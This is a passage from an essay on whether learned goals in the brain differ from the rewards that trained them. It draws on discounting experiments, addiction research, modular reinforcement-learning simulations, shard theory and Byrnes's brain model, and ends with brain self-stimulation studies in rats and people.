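People can also start treating something as a success because someone tells them to. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, found that people could learn from unfamiliar images in place of ordinary rewards when the images matched their current goal. The images also produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. Because the images were unfamiliar, past pairing with food, money or praise can't explain this.

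Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, argue that such outcomes are a third class of reward. The first class includes things like food, and the second includes things like money, which people have learned to associate with other rewards. In their view, a goal defines what counts as a reward while the person holds it. They had students learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned a point. In others, the screen first showed two abstract images, one labeled as the goal, and a correct answer made the goal image appear.

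The students learned from the goal images, but less well than from points. In the first experiment, with 54 students, they also did worse as the number of different goal images in a block rose from one to four, even though only one pair of images mattered on any trial. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people have to hold the goal in working memory, which leaves less working memory for learning the keys.

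A second experiment, with 51 students, kept the number of goal images the same but varied how easily the students could summarize them. In some blocks one feature was enough, such as when every goal image was a filled shape. In others the students had to combine shape, color and fill. They learned the keys better when one feature was enough. Molinaro and Collins propose that people compress a stable set of goals into a simple rule and eventually move it to long-term memory, where it can mark outcomes as good without effort. Their results support the benefit of simple rules, but they did not directly observe the move to long-term memory.

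In another experiment, where the goal images stayed the same throughout, the students had no preference between goal and non-goal images at first but came to prefer the goal images. This is the closest result to an instructed goal becoming something that people want for itself. But the change could also have come from ordinary association, since a goal image appeared every time a student got something right. Rigoli raises the more general possibility that people pursue what an experimenter asks for as a means to approval, and nobody has yet shown that they want it as an end. Molinaro and Collins's students were also earning course credit.

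Goals can matter more than rewards even in simple choices. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) asked people to pick either the best or the worst item from a set. Usually the most rewarding item is also the one that best fits the goal, so brain signals for reward and for goal fit are hard to tell apart. When the goal was to find the worst item, people's choices and much of their brain activity followed how well the items fitted the goal. The researchers also found separate signals for how rewarding the items were.

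People can also come to value a goal more once they have committed to it. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that people weigh costs and benefits carefully while choosing a goal, then mainly value progress towards it. Someone who has almost reached the shop to buy a stamp may therefore keep going through heavy rain that would have kept them at home earlier. They still don't want the stamp for its own sake, as a collector would, because the extra value should disappear when they give up the errand.

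If Molinaro and Collins are right, it becomes harder to define the difference between a goal and the reward that trained it. A person who resolves to leave the phone alone until lunch could count each hour without it as a success, and these successes could train further behaviour. The resolution would then supply some of the reward. The person would still need other motives to adopt the resolution, but later learning could strengthen it without food, comfort or praise.

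### Can a motive outlive its origin?

Learned rewards usually fade in the laboratory, which makes Allport's claim harder to accept. A cue that no longer leads to food gradually stops motivating animals, a process called extinction. Suppose the cue starts with a value of 1 and loses a tenth of its remaining value each time it appears without food. Its value is about 0.35 after ten appearances, 0.12 after twenty and 0.04 after thirty. A collector who has bought hundreds of stamps since the grandparent died should therefore have almost nothing left of the value that came from the grandparent's praise.

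Extinction may hide a value without removing it. Animals that have stopped responding to a cue often start again in a different place or after some time. Rigoli points out that this evidence comes from reactions to cues, and that nobody has systematically studied whether animals also start wanting things for their own sake again after they have stopped. If so, a person's old want could return years later, but they would still lose it again after enough disappointing experience.

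Money is a poor test of Allport's claim because people are still right to expect rewards from it. B. F. Skinner suggested that money is especially attractive because people have associated it with many kinds of reward, but experiments only modestly support this idea. Whether or not he was right, money still buys food, safety and other people's respect, so there is no mistaken expectation for extinction to correct. Even a miser who never spends may enjoy the security of being able to.

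A better test would use banknotes that are about to become worthless. Someone who wanted them only as a means would lose interest on hearing the news. Someone who still wanted them the next day might have a stored value for them that the news had not changed, and that value should weaken each time the notes failed to buy anything. If the person made new plans to get more notes after months of such failures, that would be stronger evidence that they wanted the notes for their own sake. Some people collect old banknotes, although they may get other rewards from it, such as the company of other collectors.

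Other rewards are harder to rule out in the case of craft. A carpenter may sand the back of a drawer that no customer will see, and keep doing so after retirement. This fits Allport's description, since the motive no longer depends on the pay that may have started it. But skilled work can be satisfying in itself. Rigoli cites evidence that very young children often act out of curiosity or for novelty, without any other benefit, so the brain probably has innate rewards that the work could provide. In that case, another reward would have replaced the original one. The motive would still be functionally autonomous, but it would not be a goal that differs from reward altogether.

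Broader aims might last longer than attachments to particular things. In Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, the brain looks for a general rule that brings reward across many settings and then pursues the rule itself. The example is Alexander the Great, who might live for conquest or for luxury:

| Setting | Chance of reward if he lives for conquest | Chance of reward if he lives for luxury |
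|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Palace | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Public square | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If Alexander spends equal time in each setting, conquest brings reward about 73% of the time and luxury about 37%, so he chooses conquest. In the palace he then tries to rouse the nobles for war, although drinking would be more rewarding there. This would be a learned goal that can oppose reward in a particular setting but still serves reward overall. The model also assumes that he sticks to his choice, so it illustrates how such an aim might work but isn't evidence that people have one.

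People form many of their broad ethical values in childhood and adolescence, and some evidence suggests that they mostly keep them as adults. But an adult who still values honesty or tradition usually has friends who approve of it, and may have chosen them for that reason. Because this approval is a reward, the value's persistence does not show that it would last without one.

The stamp collector would be a better case if every likely source of reward had gone. Such a collector would no longer enjoy looking at the stamps, have no collecting friends, and find the auctions tedious, but would still go to each one in search of the last stamp in a set. Habit could explain going to the auctions, but not writing to dealers abroad to find the stamp after the auction house closed. The collector would then be planning for an outcome that had stopped bringing reward, perhaps while wishing they could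 give up collecting.

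## Does conflict within a person show separate goal-seekers?

A collector who writes to dealers abroad while wishing to give up collecting seems to have two opposed aims. Ordinary resolutions can give the same impression. Suppose a person hands their phone to a colleague at nine in the morning and asks them to keep it until lunch, then gets it back at half past ten by pretending to expect a call from the bank. A habit could not produce either action, because handing over the phone depends on predicting what the person will want later, and the story about the bank is a new way to get messages. Someone could reasonably conclude that one part of the person wants to finish the morning's work, another wants messages, and each plans against the other. Both parts would then pass the tests for target and prediction.

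Plato made a similar argument in the *Republic*. A thirsty man may refuse to drink. Plato reasoned that one thing cannot be drawn to the water and held back from it in the same respect at the same time, so the soul must have parts. According to *You are both one self and many selves*, an article from the Institute of Art and Ideas, it is hard to say without a theory of what a self is whether such conflict reveals more than one agent. An easier question is whether a brain with one planner and one set of values could behave the same way. The person with the phone made opposite choices an hour and a half apart, so a single planner could have made both if its valuations had changed in between.

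### How one rule can reverse a preference

People and animals usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Since the 1970s the psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued that the shape of this decline explains why people break resolutions. The usual formula is:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here V is the present value of the reward, A is its value when it arrives, D is the delay, and k sets how steeply value falls with delay. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. Suppose checking messages at 10:30 is worth 4 units of reward and finishing a piece of work by 12:30 is worth 10, but the person can do only one. With delay in hours and k equal to 1, the values change during the morning as follows.

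| Time | Value of checking at 10:30 | Value of finishing at 12:30 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | 1.33 | 2.00 | Finish |
| 9:30 | 2.00 | 2.50 | Finish |
| 10:10 | 3.00 | 3.00 | None |
| 10:30 | 4.00 | 3.33 | Check |

Both values rise as the morning goes on, but the value of the nearer reward rises faster. After 10:10 the person prefers to check, although the formula, the rewards and the person's beliefs about them have not changed.

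Temporal-difference models normally use exponential discounting, which would not produce this reversal. If each hour of delay multiplies value by 0.7, finishing is always worth about 1.2 times as much as checking, because the two rewards are always two hours apart. A lower factor could make the person prefer checking, but they would then prefer it all morning.

The same formula explains why people restrict their own later choices, which economists call precommitment. At 8:30, the person can foresee that they will check the phone if it is within reach, and they value that outcome at 1.33. They value the outcome of locking the phone away at 2.00, so the lock is worth up to 0.67 units to them. By 10:30, they would give up 0.67 units to open it. A planner that can predict its own later choices could therefore buy the lock and later look for the key, pursuing a different target each time.

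Precommitment also occurs in pigeons. In an experiment Ainslie reported in 1974, pigeons usually took a small, immediate food reward instead of waiting for a larger one. A few learned to peck another key earlier in the trial when doing so removed the option of the small reward.

### Ainslie's competing interests

Ainslie describes a person as a population of interests, which are learned processes that compete or combine according to their expected reward. An interest in checking messages survives because it sometimes prevails and brings a reward. It outweighs the interest in finishing work only briefly, so the longer-term interest can prevail by leading the person to act early, for instance by putting the phone out of reach.

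People can also keep a resolution without a lock. In Ainslie's account, they do this by treating each choice as evidence about similar choices in the future. Suppose the person at 10:30 expects today's choice to settle what they do every morning from now on. Checking is ahead by 0.67 today, but finishing has the higher discounted value on each later morning. Tomorrow's rewards are worth 0.16 for checking and 0.37 for finishing. Finishing has the higher total once the choice covers at least eleven mornings, including today's. An excuse such as "just this once" is tempting because it separates today's choice from the other ten.

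Ainslie's interests all compete for reward under the same discounting rule, though they might sound like a population of goal-seekers. He argues that bargaining among them requires neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centers with incompatible goals. An interest in this sense could be a habit, a plan or a learned taste, so we can't tell from his account which interests, if any, represent a target.

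Two learners with different aims could produce the same behaviour. Suppose one learner multiplies value by 0.1 for each hour of delay, another multiplies it by 0.8, and the brain averages their estimates. The first learner favours checking all morning, while the second favours finishing. At 8:30 the average is 1.30 for checking and 2.05 for finishing, and at 10:30 it is 4.00 for checking and 3.25 for finishing. These values almost match those in the table, so observing when the person gives in would hardly help distinguish one hyperbolic rule from two disagreeing learners.

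### The dispute over two neural systems

In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen argued that brain scans showed two systems. They scanned 14 people choosing between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later, with amounts from $5 to $40 and delays of up to six weeks. Areas closely connected with dopamine neurons, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one option paid out that day. Areas in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active regardless of the delay. When people turned down money that day for more later, the lateral areas were more active than the dopamine-related ones.

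The researchers concluded that one system gives immediate rewards special weight and the other weighs rewards more evenly over time. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the findings to thirsty people choosing between small amounts of juice or water delivered over a period of minutes.

Glimcher, Kable and Louie (2007) disagreed, pointing out in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity* that a single value signal would also be stronger when money was available immediately. If a person's discount rate, k, is 0.02 per day, $20 arriving in two weeks is worth only about $15.60 to them today. A brain area that tracked value would therefore respond more to an immediate $20, even if it discounted exactly as the whole person did. To demonstrate two systems, researchers would have to find an area that discounts more steeply than the person's choices do,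 or areas that discount at different rates.

Glimcher and colleagues looked for such areas in 10 people who chose between $20 immediately and larger amounts after delays of six hours to six months. They worked out each person's discounting curve from hundreds of choices, and the steepness of these curves varied more than tenfold across people. In each person, activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex followed that person's curve. McClure's group had assigned these areas to the impatient system, but the researchers found no sign that activity in the three areas reflected different discount rates.

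The results of a second experiment were a problem for both sides. The researchers added 60 days to every delay, so that the soonest payment was two months away. Suppose k is 0.02 per day, so that a person values $44 in 60 days the same as $20 now. The simple hyperbolic formula predicts that this person will be more patient when both dates are distant, and will value about $31 in 120 days the same as $20 in 60 days. But people were as impatient as before, and their choices fitted the same curve when the researchers measured delay from the soonest payment. An impatient system that responds only to immediate money can't explain this. But if people always measured delay from the soonest reward, they would not reverse their preferences as in the phone example.

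Kable and Glimcher (2010), in *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, propose that people measure delay in this way and that a few valuation areas form a final common path to choice. However, their participants made choices about different dates in one session, rather than returning to a choice as a reward got close. A future payment to a debit card is also less tempting than a lit phone. Some broken resolutions may therefore depend less on the shape of a discounting curve than on a cue or a change in the person's state.

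People's choices may also not match how strongly each reward attracts them. Luo, Ainslie and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral and Neural Evidence of Incentive Bias for Immediate Rewards*, compared immediate rewards with delayed ones that the same people had judged equally good. They found a bias towards the immediate rewards in both behaviour and brain activity. This fits Ainslie's view that a person's decisions can be more farsighted than the attraction of the rewards would suggest. Either two goal-seekers or a single planner that considers what today's choice implies about tomorrow's could produce this gap.

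The evidence has since moved further away from the two-system account. Lakhani, Souther and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting*, combined 80 brain-scanning studies. Comparisons between impulsive and patient choices did not reliably show the effects expected if an impatient system competed with a patient one. Activity in the brain's valuation network reliably followed how much people valued the options. Difficult choices reliably engaged frontal and parietal areas, as McClure's group had also found, but these areas could help with a hard decision without favoring the later reward. Kable co-wrote the paper, although the result covers many other groups' work.

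The valuation network may still combine signals with different timescales. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports a gradient across the rat striatum, with the ventral striatum discounting future rewards least. This is almost the reverse of what the two-system account would suggest, because that account assigns the ventral striatum to the impatient system. But the rat signals concern much shorter periods than the weeks in the human experiments, and a brain scan averages over many neurons that might discount differently.

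Different rewards may also lose value at different rates. *Differences in Discounting Behavior and Brain Responses for Food and Money Reward* found that 28 people discounted both food and money exponentially, but discounted food more steeply. Such a difference could reverse some preferences. If checking loses half its value with each hour of delay and finishing loses 40%, then at 8:30 checking is worth 1.00 and finishing 1.30, but at 10:30 checking is worth 4.00 and finishing 3.60. *Reward Bases*, the model with a separate value for each kind of reward, could include different discount rates. It would still add up the values to make a choice, so the reversal would require several discount rates but not several planners.

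### Addiction as the hard case

The conflict in addiction can last for years, and people may lie, borrow money and travel long distances to get a drug they wish they didn't want. In the 2020 discussion of learned optimisers, Scholl could imagine that in addiction a learned part of the brain pursues the wrong objective. Whether addiction seems to fit that description depends partly on what kind of process drives drug use.

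Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins developed the best-known account of addiction based on habit. In their account, people first take a drug for its effects. With repetition, control shifts from the ventral to the dorsal striatum, and drug seeking becomes a habit. In some people, the habit then becomes a compulsion that persists despite serious harm. *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* similarly describes compulsion and addiction as extreme forms of habit. On this account, an addicted person might keep seeking a drug without any part of the brain representing the drug as a target.

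Lee Hogarth argues nearly the opposite in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (2020), proposing that people choose the drug because they expect it to be very valuable, especially when distressed. People with more severe dependence choose drugs more often and will pay more for them. Stress, low mood and withdrawal can increase drug choice, more so in people who have psychiatric symptoms or use drugs to cope. Animals given drugs sometimes act out of habit, but often not when the decision is complex or when their responses still earn a reward. Most human drug use involves such conditions. This view also fits the rats that, on average, still responded to devaluation after pressing for alcohol in at least 100 sessions.

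A single system of values could produce both the wish to stop and the relapse. Suppose a drink brings 3 units of pleasure plus some relief, and breaking a promise to stay sober subtracts 6. On a calm evening the relief is worth 1, so drinking comes to 3 + 1 − 6 = −2 and the person stays sober. After a terrible day the relief is worth 6, so drinking comes to 3 + 6 − 6 = 3 and the person drinks. The same planner may lead the person to pour away every bottle in the house on the calm evening and to plan a careful route to a shop that is still open after the terrible day.

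Researchers still disagree about compulsion in addiction. In *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition used in animal experiments, persistence despite bad consequences, does not capture what clinicians see in patients. They base part of their case on differences between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder. In *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, Ersche (2024) replies that they leave out what the two conditions have in common. For instance, Heinz and colleagues stress that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder avoid things to relieve anxiety, but some people with the disorder hoard, which can be rewarding in itself.

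As Ersche notes, the critics accept that drug habits exist, and they returned to the subject in Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025), *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether habits grow into compulsions and how much drug use they explain. Habitual and goal-directed drug use may both occur in one person. Someone could light a cigarette out of habit while waiting for a bus, then walk two miles in the rain that evening to buy more.

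The walk is better evidence of a goal because it can involve new routes and new excuses. In that respect, Hogarth's account fits the idea of a learned goal-seeker better than the habit account does. But it gives no reason to think the goal has its own planner. It also treats the drug as a means to relief, which is rewarding in itself, so the goal hardly differs from the reward that trained it. Stronger evidence would come from a person who, when calm, kept inventing new ways to get a drug long after it had stopped bringing pleasure or relief and after withdrawal had ended. Even then, researchers would have to show that they could stop this planning without weakening the person's planning for everything else.

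### An agent built from four learners

Separate goal-seekers might still be a good way to build a brain. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in a simulation in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Its store of each resource started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and ran down slowly with every step. The agent could see only the nearest squares and had 30,000 steps to learn to keep all four stores near their set points.

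One version had a single neural network that learned from a reward based on all four needs. The other had four networks, each of which learned from the reward for one need. Each version had about 1.09 million adjustable weights in total. To choose a move, the second version added up the values its four networks gave each direction. The table shows this with only two of the networks and three of the directions.

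| Move | Value for food | Value for water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Right | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Up | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The agent moves up, although neither network gives that move its highest value. When the networks conflict, the agent can therefore make a compromise move as well as one that either network rates highest.

The agent with four networks reached a stable balance sooner than the agent with one. The single network did well only if the researchers made the agent move at random for a long time at the start, while the four networks needed almost no random moves. When the need for food drove the agent across the grid, the network for water could also learn about the places the agent passed through. A brain with several drives might explore in the same way, without a special drive to explore.

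Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one store at 20, far above its set point. The four-network agent kept the other three stores in balance, but the single-network agent lost its balance and did not clearly recover. This is weaker evidence for the benefits of separate learners than it may seem, because the formula for the combined reward puts the single network at a disadvantage. The formula raises each store's distance from its set point to the fourth power, adds up the results and takes the square root. The fixed store is 15 units from its set point, so it adds 50,625 to the sum, and improvements in the other stores barely affect the reward. If those three stores are each 1 unit from their set points and the agent moves one of them 0.1 closer, the reward is about 0.10 when the fourth store is at its set point, but less than 0.001 when it is fixed at 20. A different way of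 combining the needs might have made the single network much more robust.

Zack Dulberg's group reported broader tests in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Agents with a separate learner for each need again explored without being instructed to, and they adapted better to changing environments. They also remained better at balancing their needs as the number of needs grew, partly because each learner could represent its task more efficiently. The researchers suggest that these advantages might explain why people have long described themselves as having several selves.

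The simulations support the claim that separate learners can be useful, but they are not evidence that brains have them, because they only compared two designs and included no measurements from people or animals. A single learner can also manage more than one need. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), a simulated agent with one learner kept two needs in balance, though its problem was simpler and the paper did not compare the two designs directly.

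Even if a brain used the four-network design, reward learning need not have built the subsystems. Dulberg and colleagues set the number of learners and each one's reward in advance, and in an animal this part of the design would come from evolution. The networks would pass the separation test, because an experimenter could remove the one for water and leave the others running. But each network stores only values for moves, so it fails the target and prediction tests. An agent can therefore contain several separate learners in constant conflict without containing any goal-seeker in the stricter sense.

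### Inner families

Some therapists treat inner conflict as a disagreement between characters. In Internal Family Systems, a therapy Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s, a person has parts with different roles. "Exiles" carry painful memories, "managers" arrange the person's life to keep the pain from surfacing, and "firefighters" act quickly to dull it when it does. The person also has a calm "Self" that can listen to the parts. A therapist might suggest that a manager made the resolution about the phone out of fear of criticism, and that a firefighter reached for the phone when the slow file let that fear surface.

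Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, took up this model in a series of essays on multi-agent models of mind that began in 2019. Sotala explained the parts in mechanical terms by imagining a robot that has to avoid repeating past disasters. The robot stores records of what went wrong, steers away from similar situations, and reacts urgently if it ends up in one. This explanation makes the model easier to connect with neuroscience. It also shows that the parts can be simple, since a stored memory, a learned avoidance response and a fast emergency response could produce much of this behavior without three agents.

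Describing a person as a set of parts can help them notice that the urge to check the phone tends to follow worry rather than boredom, and that shouting at themselves makes it worse. But such a description can fit almost any behaviour after the fact. An observer can credit a "firefighter" part when the person checks the phone and a "manager" part when they don't, and can add another part whenever the existing ones fail to explain something. Successful therapy wouldn't show that the parts are separate agents either, because talking to an imagined frightened part could change what a person expects from criticism, and a single system of values would then produce different choices.

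To be more than a description, a model of this kind would have to make predictions that could easily prove wrong. A therapist and a client could write down what one part wants and what triggers it, and researchers could then put the client in a new situation where the usual way of getting what the part wants no longer works. If the supposed part wants relief from criticism, the client should try new ways to get relief when the part is active, and do so more often than their mood, habits and general preferences would predict. Observers who had not seen the client's history would also have to agree on when the part was active.

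Evidence that the parts are separate would have to come from the brain. Researchers might find a pattern of activity that appeared whenever one part was supposedly active, in settings as different as the office and a family dinner, and that predicted the client's next plan. They would then need to test the pattern by changing it. Suppressing it should end the search for relief but leave the client equally able to plan for other things, and altering it in another way should make the client pursue a different outcome. Together, these results would be good evidence that the part is a goal-seeker. The evidence would be stronger if the conflict continued after the client had plenty of new experience of both outcomes, because that would rule out a stale value as the cause.

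## Are human values many learned parts or one learned value function?

Internal Family Systems grew out of what clients told therapists. Three other accounts of what people care about, by writers who focus mainly on AI safety, start from reward learning. All three try to explain how innate rewards, such as a sweet taste, could lead an adult to care about honesty or a football club. They differ on what this learning produces: a huge number of small goal-seekers, a looser collection of influences that each apply in certain situations, or one planner with a single running judgment of how good each thought is.

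The two views can be compared by asking how people would respond if a surgeon offered them an electrode that stimulates the brain's reward areas at the press of a button. Many healthy people would refuse, even though nothing else in their lives would produce as much reward. AI safety writers call accepting such an offer "wireheading". If reward learning built everything people want, their refusal is puzzling.

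### Circuits that act to be kept

In 2022 a user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, asked *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* Quintin Pope, then a PhD student in computer science, argued in reply that the brain is nowhere near aligned with its reward system, because most of its circuits are mesa-optimisers that aim, among other things, to be retained by the brain.

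His argument starts from pruning, the brain's slow removal of circuits it doesn't use. If a circuit happens to lead the person into situations where that circuit is needed, the brain uses it more and keeps it longer. After years of pruning, most of the remaining circuits should have this effect, which Pope compared to an instinct for self-preservation. The electrode would supply reward without any of the strategies the person has learned for getting it, so the brain would have no reason to keep them. In this account, the person refuses because the circuits that hold those strategies influence the decision.

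Pope applied the same idea to moral reasoning. Suppose someone learns as a child not to steal, and later reads about utilitarianism, which recommends whatever produces the most happiness and might approve of robbing a bank for a good cause. The person could reject the theory, use it only for questions such as which charity to support, or adopt a version with a rule against theft. In each case, the older circuit keeps control of decisions about stealing. Pope also thought that the self-preservation of circuits could explain why people want to watch sunsets, not just for sunsets to exist.

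The argument infers too quickly what circuits aim at from which circuits survive. Pruning can leave only the circuits that get used, even if no circuit does anything to get itself used. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens in the 1960s, most cells in the visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye. Disuse had weakened the connections from the closed eye, and there is no reason to think the surviving connections had been trying to survive.

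Forum readers offered simpler explanations for some of Pope's examples. People might value variety because it has brought them useful tools and foods, or because curiosity is rewarding. One reader asked whether the circuits could reason about means and ends or only followed rules of thumb that happened to work.

In reply, Pope gave up the idea of distinct agents. Only a small fraction of the brain's neurons respond to any one input, and the set changes each time, so the brain assembles a new circuit for each situation. He now compared the brain to a probability distribution over possible circuits. An inner "agent" would be a dense region of that distribution, meaning a family of similar circuits that the brain often assembles. A simple circuit could also use other circuits for strategic planning.

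After this change, the circuits no longer clearly pass the separation test, since they share their planning and have no fixed boundary. Pope later moved further from the original claim in a podcast interview with Filan (2023), where he suggested that goals do not belong to brain regions and described a person as switching between goals depending on the latest input or thought.

### Shards and a baby with a juice pouch

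Later in 2022, Pope and Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, published shard theory. A shard is a set of computations that formed through similar past rewards and becomes active in similar situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a friend's smile, which triggers reward in a person's brain. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke, and makes them more likely in similar situations.

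The theory rests on three assumptions:

- Most of the cortex starts life with roughly random connections. The genome therefore can't attach fear directly to the idea of death, because it can't specify which neurons will come to represent death.
- The brain learns a model of the world by predicting what it will sense next.
- Innate circuits produce reward, and reward makes the thoughts and actions that preceded it more likely in similar situations.

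Pope and Turner illustrate the theory with a baby. The baby waves its arms, happens to get a juice pouch to its mouth and tastes sugar. The reward strengthens whatever was active in its brain just before, including its response to the sight of the pouch. After a few such accidents, the baby reaches for a pouch when it sees one. This behavior is still close to a reflex, and it doesn't help when the pouch is out of sight.

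Meanwhile, the baby has been learning to predict what it will see, and its brain now represents a juice pouch behind the baby. When the baby turns round and gets the juice, the reward strengthens a computation that used this prediction. Further rewards add more such computations, until the baby can work out that the juice is probably in the kitchen and crawl there.

If this is right, it explains how separate learned responses could share a target. They all depend on one concept, juice, so learning that the juice has moved redirects them all. The target is juice rather than reward because the thoughts that led to the first sips were about juice. The baby had no thoughts about its reward circuits for the reward to strengthen.

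Pope and Turner describe shards that are active at the same time as bidding for plans. A bid is an influence on the brain's planning that made certain plans more likely in the past. Suppose a child sees a sibling's juice. One shard adds 5 to grabbing it and 4 to asking for some. Another, formed by a parent's approval, subtracts 6 from grabbing and adds 1 to asking. Grabbing gets −1 and asking gets 5, so the child asks. If the parent's absence leaves the second shard inactive, the child grabs the juice. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured a bid in a brain.

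A person who has never had an electrode has no shard for it, but does have shards for friends, work and perhaps a garden. The person can predict that someone with a button to activate the electrode would neglect all of these, so the existing shards weigh against getting one. Pope told Filan that reward is the "chisel" that shapes a person's values, not the thing the person values. He added that, for the same reason, people don't want brain surgery that would convince them everything was going well.

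Pope also argued that shards explain why people on a diet hide their biscuits. If a person gave fixed weights to Oreos and fitness, hiding the Oreos would be pointless. With shards, a person who is thinking in the abstract can hide the Oreos so that the sight of them doesn't activate the shard for eating them. But Ainslie's planner also puts temptations out of reach, using only one discounting rule, so hiding biscuits is weak evidence for shards.

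### One planner and a scorecard

Steven Byrnes gives the genome a larger role. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), he estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. This Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum. Its output is useless to the animal at first and improves with experience. The rest of the brain is the Steering Subsystem, which has innate rules. When an animal is undernourished, one such rule might make it hungry, increase the reward for food and reduce fertility.

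Innate rules can't refer to learned ideas, because the genome contains nothing about debt, popularity or soy sauce. Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this problem with perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one innate signal, such as the signal for a sweet taste, goosebumps or crying. Someone who imagines kittens shivering in the rain may start to cry because one predictor has learned that such thoughts tend to come before tears. Together, the predictions form a scorecard that translates any thought into terms innate circuits can use.

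Suppose a person with a free evening thinks of going to the gym. The Thought Assessors produce a scorecard for that thought, and the Steering Subsystem combines it with information about the body, such as pain or hunger, into a single judgment of how good the thought is. Byrnes calls this judgment valence. If the valence is low, the person thinks of something else, perhaps going to the café. Byrnes thinks the brain has to compare such plans one after another, because each thought is a pattern across much of the cortex and two patterns would interfere with each other.

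One of the Thought Assessors predicts valence. The Steering Subsystem often uses this estimate but sometimes overrides it, as in Byrnes's explanation of the rats that suddenly approached the salt lever. The model therefore has many learned predictions, but only one planner and one final judgment. Byrnes rejects the idea that the two subsystems are rival agents and compares them to two gears in one machine. The Steering Subsystem makes no plans, and the Learning Subsystem cannot sustain a thought whose valence is low enough.

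This model has no innate rule about electrodes. A person who thinks about having one might predict pain, loneliness or other people's contempt, and the low valence of that thought would make them drop the idea. The enormous reward has no effect yet, because imagining the electrode does not deliver it. Byrnes makes a similar point about drugs in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, where he imagines an alien who designs a brain so that the first dose of a drug creates a desire for more. A person who understands the design can defeat it by never taking the first dose.

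People usually feel that some of their desires are more their own than others. A hunger striker may see the wish for freedom as their own and hunger as an intrusion, and is more likely to make clever plans to continue the strike than to break it. Byrnes argues that both desires come from innate drives. When people make plans about themselves, they tend to think of how they look to others, which brings in social drives such as pride. Plans that restrict a person's later choices therefore tend to serve aims that other people would admire. There are exceptions, such as the person who made up a call from the bank to get their phone back.

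In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), the cognitive neuroscientist Seth Herd made a similar but simpler proposal that people's preferences, even for abstractions such as freedom, are largely the output of one critic that estimates future reward. A reader objected that heroin would excite almost anyone's reward system, yet most people don't prefer it. The reader thought the aversion must be stored in the actor, which has learned how to behave over a lifetime. Herd replied that the critic also judges the outcomes a person predicts. The thought of the high may tempt someone, but the total becomes strongly negative if they also think of withdrawal and stealing. The reply is sound, but it means that one value function isn't enough to explain a preference, because something else has to determine which outcomes come to mind.

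### When the electrode is real

A single value function can explain the refusal as easily as a set of shards can. Suppose the person, judging from other pleasures, gives the electrode a value of 5 and the predicted loss of friends and work a value of −9. The total is −4, so the person refuses. If one trial raised the electrode's value to 20, the total would be 11 and the person would want it. In shard theory, the trial would begin to build a new shard. Both theories are therefore consistent with someone refusing the electrode before the trial and being eager for it after.

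In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to stimulate their own brains. Some rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed hundreds of times an hour but soon stopped when the current was turned off. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave hungry rats a short period each day to press for either food or stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose stimulation so often that they starved, although rats with septal electrodes ate enough.

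These rats couldn't refuse in advance, because they couldn't know what the lever would do. Their behaviour supports the theories' shared prediction that experiencing direct reward can create a strong desire for it. It is harder to reconcile with the idea of self-preserving circuits, since the circuits for finding and eating food fell out of use even when the rats' lives depended on them. Pope could answer that a rat cannot foresee the consequences, but then any self-preservation in people would depend on the foresight of the whole planner, and the circuits wouldn't need an aim of their own.

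There are only a few reports of such stimulation in people:

- In 1972 Charles Moan and Robert Heath described a man who pressed a button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they disconnected it. The experiment was part of an unethical attempt to change his sexual orientation.
- In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain. She stimulated herself throughout the day and neglected her family and her hygiene. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, but she soon demanded it back.
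- In 2012 Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins described a man whose electrode, near the nucleus accumbens, treated obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. At a high setting he felt wonderful but found it too much, and he agreed to a lower one. The next day he asked to be made a little happier.

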